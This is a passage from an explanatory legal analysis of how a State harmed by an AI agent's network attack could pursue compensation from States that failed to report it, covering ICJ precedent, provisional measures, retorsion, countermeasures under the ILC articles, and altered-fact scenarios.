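| From 4 March until noon on 5 March | $15 million | No, because S still had time to report |
| The next two days | $10 million | No, because V would have needed two days to block the agent even with a report |
| From noon on 7 March until 20 March | $65 million | Yes, if V can prove that a report would have let it block the agent |

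The Court can be strict about that last condition. In 2007 it found that Serbia had failed in its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no compensation because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. V may have stronger evidence than Bosnia did, because engineers can test whether an attack on a computer network would have been blocked. V should keep the logs and have independent experts repeat the repair.

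S may argue that R also kept silent and should bear half the loss. According to the ILC's commentary, each State is separately responsible for its own wrongful conduct when several have contributed to the same damage. A report from S alone would have saved the $65 million, so V has a good argument for claiming all of it from S. The Court would not award punitive damages, however deliberate the concealment was.

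If the agent were still active, V could ask for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect a State's rights until the judgment. Within days of a hearing, the Court could order S to hand over what it knew. But according to an article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, States have failed to comply with the substance of such orders in around half of cases since 2001.

A final judgment also binds S, and the UN Security Council can act if S ignores it. But a permanent member can veto any action, as the United States did in 1986 when Nicaragua asked the Council to enforce the judgment it had won. Albania did not settle what it owed for *Corfu Channel* until the 1990s, more than forty years after the Court fixed the sum.

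### What a claim is worth without a court

Without a court, V must first send a protest, so that S cannot later claim that V acquiesced. If V also states in the protest what it wants, the two governments have a definite demand to negotiate. States settle many claims by negotiation, often with one State paying a sum without admitting fault.

V can also respond with retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no obligation of its own. It could expel some of S's diplomats, end voluntary aid, or stop inviting S's testing institute to joint evaluations. None of this requires a breach by S, so V can treat R the same way. But V must check its treaties first, because refusing to buy AI systems from S might be retorsion for one government and a breach of a trade agreement for another.

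Countermeasures go further, because they would be unlawful if S had not broken an obligation first. If a treaty allows S's airlines twenty flights a week to V, V could suspend five of them until S hands over the incident records and pays compensation. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal accepted a similar response. France had stopped Pan Am from switching passengers to smaller aircraft in London on the way to Paris, and the United States moved to suspend some Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal did not find the US response clearly disproportionate.

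The ILC's articles limit what V may do. It must first call on S to comply, then announce the suspension and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights before doing so. The suspension must be in proportion to the injury, and V must lift it once S has complied and made good the damage. V may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or disregard the protection of diplomats. If S has stopped the breach and a court that can make binding orders is hearing the dispute, V must suspend its countermeasures.

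V would also suspend R's flights at its own risk. If its argument from *Corfu Channel* is wrong, V will have broken its air treaty with R without an excuse, and R could take countermeasures in return. V should therefore limit itself to protest and retorsion against R unless it has strong evidence and good legal advice.

Other governments that want to help V are free to use retorsion, but the ILC left open whether an uninjured State may take countermeasures on another's behalf.

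### The same dispute with two facts changed

Without its note, R would have signed on the same terms as everyone else. It would probably have owed V a report by noon on 5 March and broken that duty. V would then have a much stronger legal basis for suspending R's flights. V could also claim the $65 million from either government, though not the full sum from both. But R would still have no declaration, so no court could hear V's claim against it.

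Now suppose the statement also says, "This text creates no rights or obligations under international law." R then owes V nothing under the pledge, with or without its note. S owes nothing under the joint statement either, so V has to rely on the prime minister's speech.

The clause changes how her later speech sounds, though it does not cover the speech directly. "You can hold us to that" seemed to confirm a legal duty when S had already accepted one, but after a text that disclaims any such duty, it sounds more like a politician asking for trust. A court that reads such promises narrowly would probably find S not bound, though the result would be different if she had said that S considered itself *legally* bound.

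V could still protest and use retorsion against both governments. But if V had already suspended five of S's weekly flights as a countermeasure, V itself would probably be in breach, and S could claim compensation.
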